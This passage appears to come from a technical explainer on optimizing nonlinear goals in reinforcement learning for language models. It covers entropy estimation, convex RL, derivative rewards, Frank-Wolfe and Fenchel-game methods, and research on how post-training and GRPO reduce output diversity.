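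*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) applies the idea to fairness. It replaces Harsanyi's axioms with ones that allow a concern for people's chances, and derives a quadratic function for social welfare. In the kidney case, welfare could be Ann's chance multiplied by Bob's, which is 0 if either patient is certain to get the kidney and 0.25 for a fair toss. Expressing this as an expected reward would require running the lottery twice and giving the reward only if Ann wins the first time and Bob the second.

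### Entropy and log-likelihood

Entropy has no finite degree. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) gives a short proof that entropy has no unbiased estimator. The expected value of any estimator based on N draws is a polynomial in the probabilities, and entropy is not a polynomial.

The difference is greatest for rare answers. If a model that always answers B shifts 0.001 of its probability to A, its entropy rises by about 7.9 per unit of probability moved. For a shift of one in a million, the rate is about 14.8, and it grows without limit as the shift gets smaller. For an expected score on n draws, the rate can never exceed n times the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

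A group reward can still approximate entropy. Entropy equals an infinite sum whose kth term is 1/k times the chance that the first draw does not reappear in the next k draws. The first term is the chance that two draws differ, which is 0.62 for the example model. A third draw adds the second term and brings the total to 0.82. Ten draws bring it to 1.02, against a true entropy of 1.03. But the example model has only three possible answers, while a real prompt has an enormous number of possible responses. Paninski warns that the usual estimates of entropy, even with standard corrections, are badly biased when there are at least about as many possible outcomes as draws.

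His proof applies to a grader who sees only the outputs. A developer who can read the model's probabilities can estimate the entropy from a single output y, because the expected value of −log π(y) is exactly the entropy. As with the KL penalty, the score for a given output then changes as the model's probabilities change.

Log-likelihood, the standard objective for learning to predict text, has no finite degree either. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the texts in a collection. If the model gives one of those texts zero probability, the log-likelihood is minus infinity, whereas a group of draws always has a finite score. But a group reward can still rank policies the same way. For 1,000 texts, the reward is 1 if 1,000 draws, each from the right prompt, reproduce them all in order, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the likelihood of the texts,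 and taking the logarithm doesn't change which policy ranks higher. The reward would almost always be 0, so it would be useless in practice.

### A few runs or endlessly many

For agents, researchers usually apply a nonlinear goal F to the occupancy measure, which is an average over infinitely many runs. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* that this may be the wrong quantity. A trading strategy runs only once in the real world, so its owner cares about how that run goes. The owner would instead compute F from the frequencies within each possible run, then average the results over the runs that might happen. The two methods agree for an ordinary reward, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, but they usually differ for a nonlinear goal.

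Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the gap. If F is concave, then

the average of F(frequencies in n runs) ≤ F(average frequencies).

The sign is reversed for a convex F, which is the version Mutti and colleagues print. Entropy is concave, so scoring the averaged distribution overstates how much variety anyone will see in a small sample. The frequencies in a single draw always have an entropy of 0 because only one answer occurs. For the example model, the average entropy rises to 0.43 with two draws and 0.92 with ten, and approaches 1.03 as the number of draws grows.

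Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from training for endless runs and then deploying for n. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

4LT × √(2S × log(4T/δ) / n),

where T is the number of steps in a run, S is the number of states, and L limits how fast F can change as the frequencies change. The bound shrinks with the square root of n, so dividing it by ten takes a hundred times as many runs. It is also loose. With 3 states, 6 steps, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 146 for a single run, although no two values of F can then differ by more than 2, and it is uninformative below roughly 5,300 runs. For entropy no finite L exists, because its slope is infinite at zero probability.

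Their experiments are better evidence that the loss can be real. In one, an agent moved among three states for six steps and had to spread its visits evenly. The policy that was best for endless runs chose randomly in all three states, so some runs were uneven by chance. The best policy for a single run was deterministic, kept track of where it had been, and spread its visits evenly every time. The single-run policy, which used memory, also did better than the randomizing policy in a small investment problem with a risk-averse goal and in a task of copying an expert's visit frequencies.

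Mutti and colleagues turn the single-run goal back into an ordinary reward by extending the decision process so that each state is the entire history so far. The reward is 0 until the last step, when the agent receives F of the frequencies in its history. Standard methods then apply, but the number of histories exceeds S raised to the power T. With three states, there are more than 729 histories for six steps and more than 531,441 for twelve. A policy that depends only on the current state is much smaller, but in general it can't reach the optimum.

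Remembering the current run doesn't help an agent when the goal compares separate runs. The agent can alternate between A and B within a conversation, but not across customers whose conversations it never sees together. For policies that depend only on the current state, Subramani and colleagues show that functions of the occupancy measure can express more goals than scores on single runs can. They prove that two such policies with the same occupancy measure also produce the same distribution of runs, so some function of the occupancy measure can express any goal that scores single runs. But scores on single runs can't express some functions of the occupancy measure, including the preference for an even split of A and B.

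### Lists of answers in one output

A designer can also ask the model to write several answers in a single output. The grader scores the whole list, so an ordinary fixed reward can count the correct answers in it. If the example model must list two different answers, "A, B" scores 2 and "A, C" scores 1, so the best policy is to write "A, B" every time. If the model instead drew two answers independently, choosing A or B with equal probability, it would produce both only half the time.

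Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B in this way. It reasoned once and then wrote three answers. The reward was the number of correct answers, plus a bonus for keeping all three distinct. The tasks were trivia questions with some of the necessary information removed, small programming problems, and medical diagnosis from a short description of symptoms, where several diagnoses may be acceptable. For comparison, they trained a model to give one answer and sampled it three times. They also asked the same model to write a list.

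| Task | Method | Coverage | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Single-answer model, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| | Single-answer model, asked for a list | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| | Trained on lists | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| Trivia | Single-answer model, sampled three times | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| | Single-answer model, asked for a list | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
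| | Trained on lists | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| Programming | Single-answer model, sampled three times | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| | Single-answer model, asked for a list | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| | Trained on lists | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

Coverage here is the number of correct answers in a set of three. Training on lists gave the highest coverage on every task and used the fewest tokens, since the model didn't repeat its reasoning for each answer. Asking for a list without the training helped less, and didn't help at all on programming. When the researchers collected 30 diagnoses per patient from each model, the one trained on lists produced about eight different diagnoses and the single-answer model about four. In diagnosis, though, the first answer on the list was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer.

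In a second version, the model also wrote its confidence in each answer, and the average squared error of these confidences was subtracted from its reward. The calibration error, meaning the average gap between the stated confidence that the list contained a correct answer and how often it contained one, fell from 0.13 to 0.02 in diagnosis but only from 0.47 to 0.44 on trivia. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although its lists contained the right answer less than 30% of the time.

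A list helps a doctor who wants to see every plausible diagnosis, but it helps less with a goal that spans many users, such as variety in baby names. If every parent receives the same three names and picks the first, the names are as uniform as before. Likewise, a model that writes "A 0.45, B 0.45, C 0.10" does not necessarily give those answers with those probabilities. A program outside the model could produce varied answers from the same list by drawing one item at random with the stated probabilities.

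### What the agent could have done

A grader cannot check some goals no matter how many outputs it scores together. Suppose a robot should always be able to return to its starting point. It goes through a door, finishes its work on the other side and never tries to come back. The log is the same whether or not the door locked behind it, so even a thousand such logs would not show whether the robot could have returned.

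Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call these modal tasks, after the philosophical term for what is possible or necessary. They define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the transition function, which determines where each action leads. In any one environment, the transition function is fixed, so the modal reward is an ordinary reward and the goal is linear. For example, a designer with a map of the building could list the rooms that have no way back and penalize entering them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment, unless the dependence on the transition function doesn't affect the ranking. They consider relying on a map unsatisfactory, because much of the point of reinforcement learning is to state tasks for environments that nobody has mapped.

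They give a practical reason to want such goals. An agent trained in an imperfect simulator may learn to pass very close to unsafe states. The goal "never enter a state from which you could quickly reach an unsafe one" leaves a margin for the simulator's errors, unlike "never enter an unsafe state". Research on preventing side effects, such as irreversible damage, often has a similar aim.

Skalse and Abate sketch a method but do not implement it. While doing its main task, the agent also learns how well it could return to the start if it tried. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can estimate this from experience gathered while the agent does something else. The agent then receives its usual reward multiplied by a number that is 0 where return is impossible and approaches 1 where return is easy. The reward for entering a room therefore changes during training, as the agent's estimate of its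 chance of getting back improves. Skalse and Abate warn that an agent busy with its main task may rarely explore the ways back, and so would learn slowly whether they exist.

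## Optimizing a nonlinear goal with rewards that change during training

A developer can also use a reward that changes during training, like the one Skalse and Abate sketch for the robot, to optimize smooth goals that depend on the whole output distribution, such as entropy, which no fixed score for a group of answers can express. The developer gives each output a derivative reward, which measures how fast the goal would improve if that output became slightly more likely. The developer then trains briefly on these rewards and recomputes them for the new policy. Because each answer gets its own reward, there is no need to work out how much each one contributed to a group's score.

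### The derivative reward

Suppose a designer wants a policy to give A and B half the time each and never to give C, the wrong answer. One way to write this goal is minus the squared distance from the target (0.5, 0.5, 0):

F = −(a − 0.5)² − (b − 0.5)² − c².

The example model, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has a value of −0.08, and the target has the highest possible value, 0. Differentiating F gives the scores:

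- A: −2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0
- B: −2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.4
- C: −2 × 0.2 = −0.4

Based on these scores, moving 0.01 of probability from C to B should raise F by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, and the actual gain is 0.0078. Moving 0.2 reaches the target but raises F by 0.08, half the predicted 0.16, because the derivatives shrink as the probability moves.

The chain rule explains why a standard training step works with these scores. A model's probabilities depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If θ is one of the parameters, then

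dF/dθ = the sum over all outputs y of ∂F/∂π(y) × dπ(y)/dθ.

The gradient of a goal F that depends on the output probabilities π(y) is the sum over outputs y of ∂F/∂π(y) × dπ(y)/dθ. For an expected reward with fixed scores r(y), the gradient is the sum of r(y) × dπ(y)/dθ. The two gradients are therefore equal at each training step if r(y) is set to the current value of ∂F/∂π(y) and held fixed for that step. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula for agents, with the occupancy measure in place of the output probabilities.

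Adding the same number to every score doesn't change this gradient, because the probabilities always add up to 1. GRPO therefore does little harm when it subtracts the group's mean, but it also divides by the standard deviation. The derivative rewards shrink toward zero as the policy approaches the target, so the updates should become smaller, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the updates larger again.

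If the developer froze the scores at 0, 0.4 and −0.4 and trained to convergence, the model would always give B. That policy has a value of −0.5, much worse than the starting policy's −0.08. Recomputing the scores during training prevents this, because B's score falls as B becomes more common and reaches 0 when its probability is 0.5. At the target, all three scores are 0, so every policy has the same expected score, including one that always gives C.

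### Machina's local utility functions

The idea also appeared in economics, in the debate over the independence axiom. *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (Machina, 1982) showed that the basic tools of expected utility theory don't depend on that axiom. They need only smooth preferences, meaning preferences that a differentiable function of the probabilities can represent. Near any given lottery, a person with smooth preferences ranks small changes as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which Machina called the local utility function. For a policy on a single prompt, the local utility function is the derivative reward.

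In *Local utility functions*, Bardsley (1993) notes that the local utility function can change when risk changes a lot, so freezing the scores fails. The 2024 paper *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* connects local utilities to the influence function in statistics, which measures how much a result changes when one observation gets slightly more weight. It also shows that the full set of local utilities determines which preferences between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed with any third lottery.

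Before training, a designer can check whether a goal's derivative rewards ever favor a wrong answer over a correct one. For accuracy plus half the chance that two samples differ, the rewards are 1 − a, 1 − b and −c. A's reward is never negative and C's is never positive, so moving probability from C to A never lowers the goal. The squared-distance goal fails this check. For a model that always gives A, the rewards are −1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the wrong answer C gets a higher reward than the correct answer A. Moving 0.01 of probability from A to C raises F from −0.5 to about −0.49, because A is so far above its target. A designer who considers that unacceptable should change the goal.

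### Frank-Wolfe steps

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method in 1956 that uses derivatives in larger steps. At each step, the developer finds the policy that is best for the current scores and mixes a little of it into the current policy. For the example model, the best policy is "always B". Giving it a weight of 0.1 multiplies all the old probabilities by 0.9 and adds 0.1 to B's. Repeating this for the squared-distance goal gives:

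| Step | A | B | C | Goal | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Policy to mix in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | −0.080 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.40 | Always B |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.180 | −0.052 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.36 | Always B |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.433 | 0.162 | −0.040 | 0.19 | 0.13 | −0.32 | Always A |
| 3 | 0.465 | 0.390 | 0.146 | −0.035 | 0.07 | 0.22 | −0.29 | Always B |
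| 4 | 0.418 | 0.451 | 0.131 | −0.026 | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.26 | Always A |

Each policy added to the mixture always gives a single answer, but the mixture approaches an even split. If the weight stays at 0.1, C loses a tenth of its probability at every step, and A's probability ends up alternating between about 0.47 and 0.53. A smaller weight narrows this range.

For a concave goal, the policy falls short of the best one by at most the highest score minus the policy's average score. The example model's average score is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04, so this bound is 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.36, while the true shortfall is 0.08. The bound is zero only for an optimal policy, so a developer can use it to decide when to stop training.

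This limit has an interpretation in game theory. The players are a large population of copies of the model, and the reward for an answer depends on how often the whole population gives it. If the limit is zero, no single copy could earn more by answering differently, so the population is in a Nash equilibrium. Matthieu Geist and coauthors proved that the best policies for a concave goal are exactly these equilibria, and *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) builds on their theorem.

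### Exploring without a reward

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, used Frank-Wolfe steps to train agents that have no task yet and should visit as many different states as possible. Their main goal is the entropy of the distribution of visits. If an agent spends a share d(s) of its time in state s, the derivative reward for that state is −log d(s) − 1, so rarely visited states score higher. Each round has four parts:

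1. Estimate how often the current mixture of policies visits each state.
2. Compute the derivative rewards from those frequencies.
3. Train a new policy on these rewards with any standard algorithm.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with weight η and multiply the older weights by 1 − η.

For a smooth concave goal, they prove that the shortfall after T rounds is at most

B × exp(−ηT) + 2βε₀ + ε₁ + ηβ.

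Here B bounds the derivative rewards and the initial shortfall, and β limits how quickly the rewards can change as the distribution changes. The first term is what remains of the initial shortfall. The others come from errors in the estimated frequencies (ε₀), imperfect training in each round (ε₁), and the size of the step. With the recommended settings, reducing the shortfall to ε takes about (10β/ε) × log(10B/ε) rounds, regardless of the number of states.

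The bound can greatly overestimate the number of rounds needed. For the squared-distance goal, B = 2 and β = 2, so the bound gives about 15,200 rounds for a shortfall of 0.01, but the run in the table gets there in ten. Entropy isn't smooth enough for the theorem, so Hazan and colleagues add a small constant inside the logarithm to keep the slope finite. With this change, the required number of rounds does grow with the number of states.

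In experiments they call preliminary, the researchers trained small neural networks to control a simulated car, a pendulum and a walking robot called Ant. The entropy of the visits rose from round to round, and as the mixture gained policies, Ant reached more distinct locations in the same amount of time. To estimate Ant's visits, the researchers had to compress its 29-number state to seven numbers and count visits to the cells of a grid.

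### A game between rewards and policies

Zahavy and colleagues generalize this procedure by treating the training as a game. They minimize a convex cost f, which here is the squared distance from the target, or −F. Their main tool is the Fenchel conjugate,

f*(λ) = the largest value of λ·d − f(d) over all d.

The list λ assigns a cost to each output, d is a list of probabilities, and λ·d is the average cost. When f is convex, the same operation recovers it:

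f(d) = the largest value of λ·d − f*(λ) over all λ.

Each λ defines a flat surface that touches f from below, and at every point f equals the height of the highest one. For the squared distance from a target t, the conjugate f* is λ·t + |λ|²/4, where |λ|² is the sum of the squared costs. At the example model, the best λ is (0, −0.4, 0.4), the negative of the derivative rewards. Then λ·d = −0.04 and f* = −0.12, and their difference, 0.08, is the squared distance.

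Minimizing f thus becomes a zero-sum game with the payoff λ·d − f*(λ). One algorithm, the cost player, chooses λ to make the payoff large, and another, the policy player, chooses a policy to make it small. For any fixed λ, the policy player faces a standard reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ. The full algorithm takes only a few lines:

1. Choose an algorithm for each player and a number of rounds, K.
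2. In round k, the cost player sets λ using the policies from the earlier rounds.
3. The policy player trains on the reward −λ and returns a policy.
4. After K rounds, return the average of the K policies.

The cost player can use a simple rule called "follow the leader", which chooses the λ that would have done best against the earlier policies. This λ is the derivative of f at the average of those policies, so the policy player receives the derivative rewards. If the policy player also finds the best policy for each λ, the algorithm is Frank-Wolfe with a weight of 1/k for the newest policy. Other pairs of algorithms reproduce known methods for imitating an expert or satisfying constraints.

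The guarantee relies on regret, which is how much worse a player did per round than it would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. The payoff is linear in d, so the best fixed λ depends only on the average policy. If the cost player has low regret, the average payoff over the rounds is therefore almost f(average policy). If the policy player has low regret, the average payoff is not much above what the optimal policy would have obtained, which is at most the lowest possible f. The average policy's shortfall is thus at most the sum of the two regrets. For the algorithms that Zahavy and colleagues consider, this shortfall is of order 1/√K.

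This argument applies to the average of the policies, not to the last one. Suppose the first policy in the example is "always A". The scores for A, B and C are then −1, 1 and 0, so the second policy is "always B". The average of the two is exactly the target, with a cost of 0, but the second policy alone has a cost of 0.5. All the scores are now zero, so the third policy could be "always C". Later rounds would correct for this in the average, but a developer who kept only the third policy would have a model that is always wrong.

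The policy player can also make a single update per round instead of training to the end. Zahavy and colleagues prove that one such algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to reach an error of ε, compared with 1/ε³ when each round finds a nearly optimal policy. Both results assume an ideal cost player. In practice, the cost player has to estimate the occupancy measure from samples, which may raise the number needed back to 1/ε³ unless it reuses old data. Their experiments were small tests in grid worlds.

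### Hidden convexity

An agent can follow an average of several policies by picking one at random for each run, but for a large language model this would require storing many versions of the model. Averaging the networks' parameters instead gives a single network, but its output distribution generally doesn't equal the average of the original networks' distributions.

Even averaging the action probabilities in each state can give the wrong result, as Hazan and colleagues prove with a six-state example. In a similar example with three rooms, an agent first turns left or right, then chooses between rooms 1 and 2 on the left or rooms 2 and 3 on the right. One policy turns left with probability 1/3 and then always enters room 1, while on the right it picks either room with equal probability. This policy and its mirror image both visit the three rooms equally often, with an entropy of 1.10. Averaging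 their action probabilities gives visit frequencies of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which lowers the entropy to 1.08. This can happen because entropy, though concave in the occupancy measure, isn't concave in the action probabilities that training adjusts.

Gradient methods can nevertheless find the best policy because of a property called hidden convexity. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and Hu, 2024) studies costs of the form H(c(x)), where H is convex and c is an invertible change of variables. Changing x by some distance must change c(x) by at least a fixed fraction of that distance. For agents, x is the list of action probabilities and c(x) is the occupancy measure. The paper proves that, for suitably smooth functions, any point where a gradient step would leave x unchanged is a global optimum.

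For example, the cost −x² isn't convex for x between a small positive number and 1, but in terms of u = x² it is the straight line −u. Gradient descent therefore moves steadily to the best point, x = 1. The condition fails if the range includes 0. The slope there is zero, so gradient descent that starts at 0 stays there, even though it is the worst point. An agent faces the same problem if it never visits some state, because changing its behavior in that state has no effect on the occupancy measure.

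For policies that list a separate probability for every action in every state, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent approaches the best policy, with a shortfall of order 1/t after t steps. For strongly concave goals, such as the squared-distance goal, the shortfall shrinks exponentially. Both results apply to the latest policy, without averaging, but they assume exact gradients and a nonzero chance of starting in every state. Fatkhullin and colleagues use only one gradient estimate per step, which can be noisy as long as it is right on average. The number of steps needed for an error of ε then grows roughly as 1/ε³, or as 1/ε for strongly convex costs.

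Hidden convexity doesn't ensure fast progress. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite a hidden convex function and a starting point from which any descent method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables to reduce the function's value by 75%.

### Neural networks

None of these theorems guarantees a global optimum for a large neural network, whose parameters determine the output distribution in a complicated way. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that nonlinear goals don't make this fundamentally worse. Even when the goal is an expected reward, methods such as PPO search only for a local optimum. They improve the policy in small steps, each based on a linear approximation, and penalize or limit large changes. With derivative rewards, the same steps apply to any differentiable goal.

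Milosevic and Scherf describe PPO-style training as mirror descent, where each step maximizes the predicted gain minus a penalty for distance from the current policy. The penalty matters more for a nonlinear goal, because the derivative rewards are accurate only near the current policy. They argue that the distance should reflect changes in the occupancy measure. They tested a method based on this on a grid of 25 squares, where two policies had to behave differently from each other while staying close to a given policy. The method found a nearly optimal solution, but they leave to future work larger tests and proofs that such steps improve neural-network policies.

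Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, must be modified to work with derivative rewards. It relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. For a nonlinear goal, the value of an action also depends on how often the agent does the same thing in other runs, so solving the equation no longer gives the best policy.

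Some methods for language models also use rewards that depend on the policy's current distribution. For example, inverse probability scaling does this to encourage variety, and the witness advantage does it to match a population's views. CVaR has its own algorithm.

### Estimating the derivative from a few answers

Derivative rewards depend on probabilities that a developer may have to estimate. A natural method is to draw eight answers and use their frequencies as estimates, but the frequency used to score each answer then includes that answer itself. This overestimates the answer's probability, on average by 0.11 if the true probability is 0.1 and by 0.07 if it is 0.45. The squared-distance reward then penalizes rare answers too heavily. If the target is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), training on these scores leads to about (0.467, 0.467, 0.067), and more training doesn't remove the error. For this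 goal, the developer can correct the error by scoring each answer using the frequencies among the other seven.

That remedy isn't enough for entropy, because the logarithm of a noisy frequency is biased. If C has a probability of 0.2, it is missing from the other seven answers 21% of the time, and its estimated score is then infinite. Using the model's own probabilities avoids the problem for exact texts. But if the designer wants varied ideas, the score depends on the total probability of all wordings of an idea, which the model doesn't directly provide.

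For agents, Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating the occupancy measure, because estimates of a distribution over many states improve slowly. Standard methods can estimate the expected total of any fixed reward and its gradient, so Zhang and colleagues use the Fenchel conjugate to search for the reward that matches the goal's derivative at the current policy. The error of the resulting gradient shrinks as one over the square root of the number of runs. Zahavy and colleagues object that this method requires solving a new game at every step, and that its convergence theorem assumes an exact solution. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) proposes a more direct algorithm, which starts from a uniform guess of the occupancy measure and uses the goal's derivative as the reward.

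Another difficulty is that derivative rewards rarely reinforce answers the model almost never gives. If B's probability is 0.001, its derivative reward may be high, but a group of eight contains B less than 1% of the time, and nothing reinforces B in the other groups. Derivative rewards are therefore better at preserving variety than at restoring it once it is lost.

### Goals that are not concave

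For a goal that isn't concave, the result can depend on where training starts. The company that wants consistent answers values a policy at a² + 0.9b², so the derivative rewards are 2a for A, 1.8b for B and 0 for C. For the example model, these are 1.0 for A and 0.54 for B, and training leads to "always A", the best policy. For a model that starts at (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), they are 0.6 and 1.08, so training leads to "always B". At "always B", the derivative rewards are 0 for A and 1.8 for B, so training stays at a value of 0.9 although 1 is possible. Training can even get stuck at a goal's lowest possible value. If the goal is the chance that two samples contain both A and B, a model that always gives C has a value of zero, and all its derivative rewards are zero too.

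The Fenchel game still provides some information in such cases. In effect, it replaces the goal with the lowest concave goal that is nowhere below it. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the best achievable value then lies between the value of the returned policy and the value of the game. If the two are close, the policy is nearly optimal. If they are far apart, either the policy is poor or the replacement goal overstates the best achievable value, and the bounds don't show which.

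## Variety among good answers

To write a derivative reward for variety, a designer must first define variety. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over all possible outputs, right or wrong. A policy has even coverage if it gives every correct answer with the same probability and never gives a wrong one. A designer may also care about how much the ideas differ across a handful of answers to the same prompt.

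These goals can conflict even on the three-answer prompt. Suppose A and B are the same proof in different words, while C, the wrong answer, takes a different approach. Let the distance in meaning be 0.1 between A and B, and 1 between C and either of them.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Entropy | Chance that two draws give both A and B | Average distance between two draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
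| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The uniform policy has the highest entropy, although it is wrong a third of the time. The even split has the best coverage, but two draws from it never differ by more than wording. A model that maximized the average distance between draws would give the wrong answer about half the time. On a question that divides the public, a designer may prefer to match survey frequencies rather than cover the answers evenly.

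### How much variety post-training removes

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured its effect on the variety of answers, stage by stage, in Olmo 3, a family of open models with published intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 models with 7 billion parameters each, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to fiction. Their main measure of variety is the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers, which they compute with a separate language model.

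The Think and Instruct model lines both go through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits it to comparisons between answers, and then reinforcement learning. The Think line learns from the reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct line learns from a broader mix of sources. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

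| Model line | Change in fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

These figures are percentages of the base model's variety. Another measure, the Vendi score, converts the similarities between answers in a sample into an effective number of different answers. For 16 answers, it ranges from 1, if all are the same, to 16, if they have nothing in common. The score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the finished models, and to 1.3 on grade-school math.

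A model's answers can become more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge also preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57–64% on math, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. Narrowing among correct answers also coincided with smaller gains from repeated sampling. On grade-school math, a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, though the Think model also had much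 less room to improve.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, found a similar trade-off in Llama-3-8B. Ten answers to an open-ended prompt had 8.13 distinct meanings on average before post-training and 2.58 afterward, while the average reward-model score rose from 1.28 to 7.62.

Reinforcement learning is therefore only one cause of lost variety, and in Olmo 3 it was not the largest. But RL-Zero, which kept its variety, scored only 50–61% on grade-school math, compared with 93% for Think. Simple models of training suggest that the most variety is lost later in training, when few errors are left.

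### How ties break during training

If A and B both score 1, every split of probability between them has the same expected reward, so the final split depends on how training moves the probabilities. Language models compute probabilities from numbers called logits. The probability of answer i is exp(zᵢ)/Z, where zᵢ is its logit and Z is the sum of exp(z) over all answers. In the simplest case, each answer has its own logit, and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in tiny steps.

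Let a, b and c be the three probabilities and J = a + b the success rate. Differentiating J gives the rate at which each logit changes:

- A: a × (1 − J)
- B: b × (1 − J)
- C: −c × J

Both correct answers get the same advantage, 1 − J, but each logit's change is also proportional to the answer's current probability. Since log(a/b) is the difference between the logits of A and B, it changes at the rate

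(a − b) × (1 − J).

For the example model, this is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A starts ahead, so its lead grows, but the growth slows as errors become rare.

A conserved quantity shows how far the lead can grow. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyzes this kind of training through the numbers v = exp(−z). Each v changes at the rate −(r − J)/Z, which depends on the answer only through its reward r. A and B have the same reward, so the difference between their v's never changes. If the logits start as the logarithms of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the v's start at 2, 3.33 and 5, and the difference stays at 1.33. The sum of the logits is constant too, and together these facts determine the whole path:

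| Error rate | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.593 | 0.307 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.782 | 0.208 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.904 | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.965 | 0.035 | 28 |

B gains a little at first, as probability moves from C to both correct answers. Most of B's decline comes after the model is already right 90% of the time.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general form of this equation but argue for a stronger result, that a small lead sets off a feedback loop in which the ratio grows exponentially even when rewards are equal. Exponential growth would require the advantage to stay roughly constant, but for tied correct answers the advantage equals the error rate, which falls toward zero. In the long run, the ratio here grows only with the square root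 of training time, so doubling the ratio takes four times as much training. They are still right about the direction, since A's share approaches 1 as errors vanish.

The update rule also affects the ratio between tied answers. Natural gradient ascent, which measures step sizes by how much the distribution changes, leaves this ratio unchanged. Idealized GRPO on logits follows the path shown in the table, but faster, because on a single prompt it follows the gradient of an increasing function of J. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also concludes that GRPO widens the gaps between correct answers.

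*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO differently and finds that it keeps the ratios roughly constant on average, but does not restore them after random sampling shifts them. By contrast, the same analysis finds that under STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, one correct answer comes to dominate the others.

Sampling hurts the rarer answer in any case. When B's probability has fallen to 0.095, about 45% of groups of eight contain no B, and those groups can't reinforce it. In a real network, answers share parameters instead of having separate logits. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists further suspected causes of falling entropy, including PPO's limits on updates, the network's architecture, and random errors that build up over long training.

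### What the KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty breaks the tie between A and B by keeping the reference model's ratio of 5 to 3, whatever the value of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives the general rule for any two answers:

log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(ref(A)/ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

With equal rewards the last term is zero, so if the reference model favors A by a million to one, the optimum does too.

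Almost equal rewards are worse for variety. The rule gives the logarithm of the ratio, so the ratio itself contains the factor exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), which can be enormous even for a small difference in reward if β is small. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as one that was equally likely under the reference model. Even if the grader scores A at 1 and B at 0.99, the ratio rises from 1.7 to about 37,000. A gap that small may be noise in the grader, and uncertainty about the reward is a reason to keep both answers.

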